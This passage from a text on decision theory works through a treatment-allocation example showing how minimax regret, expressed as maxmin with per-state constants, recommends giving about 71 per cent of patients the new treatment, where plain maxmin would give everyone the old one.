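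Minimax regret is another alternative to the worst case, and Kosoy notes that it reduces to the maxmin rule if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. For the choice between an old treatment that cures 40 per cent of patients and a new one that cures either 20 or 90 per cent, this means giving each state a constant equal to 1 minus its best possible cure rate, which is 0.6 in the first state and 0.1 in the second. If a share s of patients gets the new treatment, the value of the split is the smaller of 1 − 0.2s and 0.5 + 0.5s, which is highest when s is 5/7, the same 71 per cent as before. A set of pairs can therefore represent a planner who ought to split patients between the treatments, whereas a maxmin planner with the same two priors and no constants would give everyone the old one.
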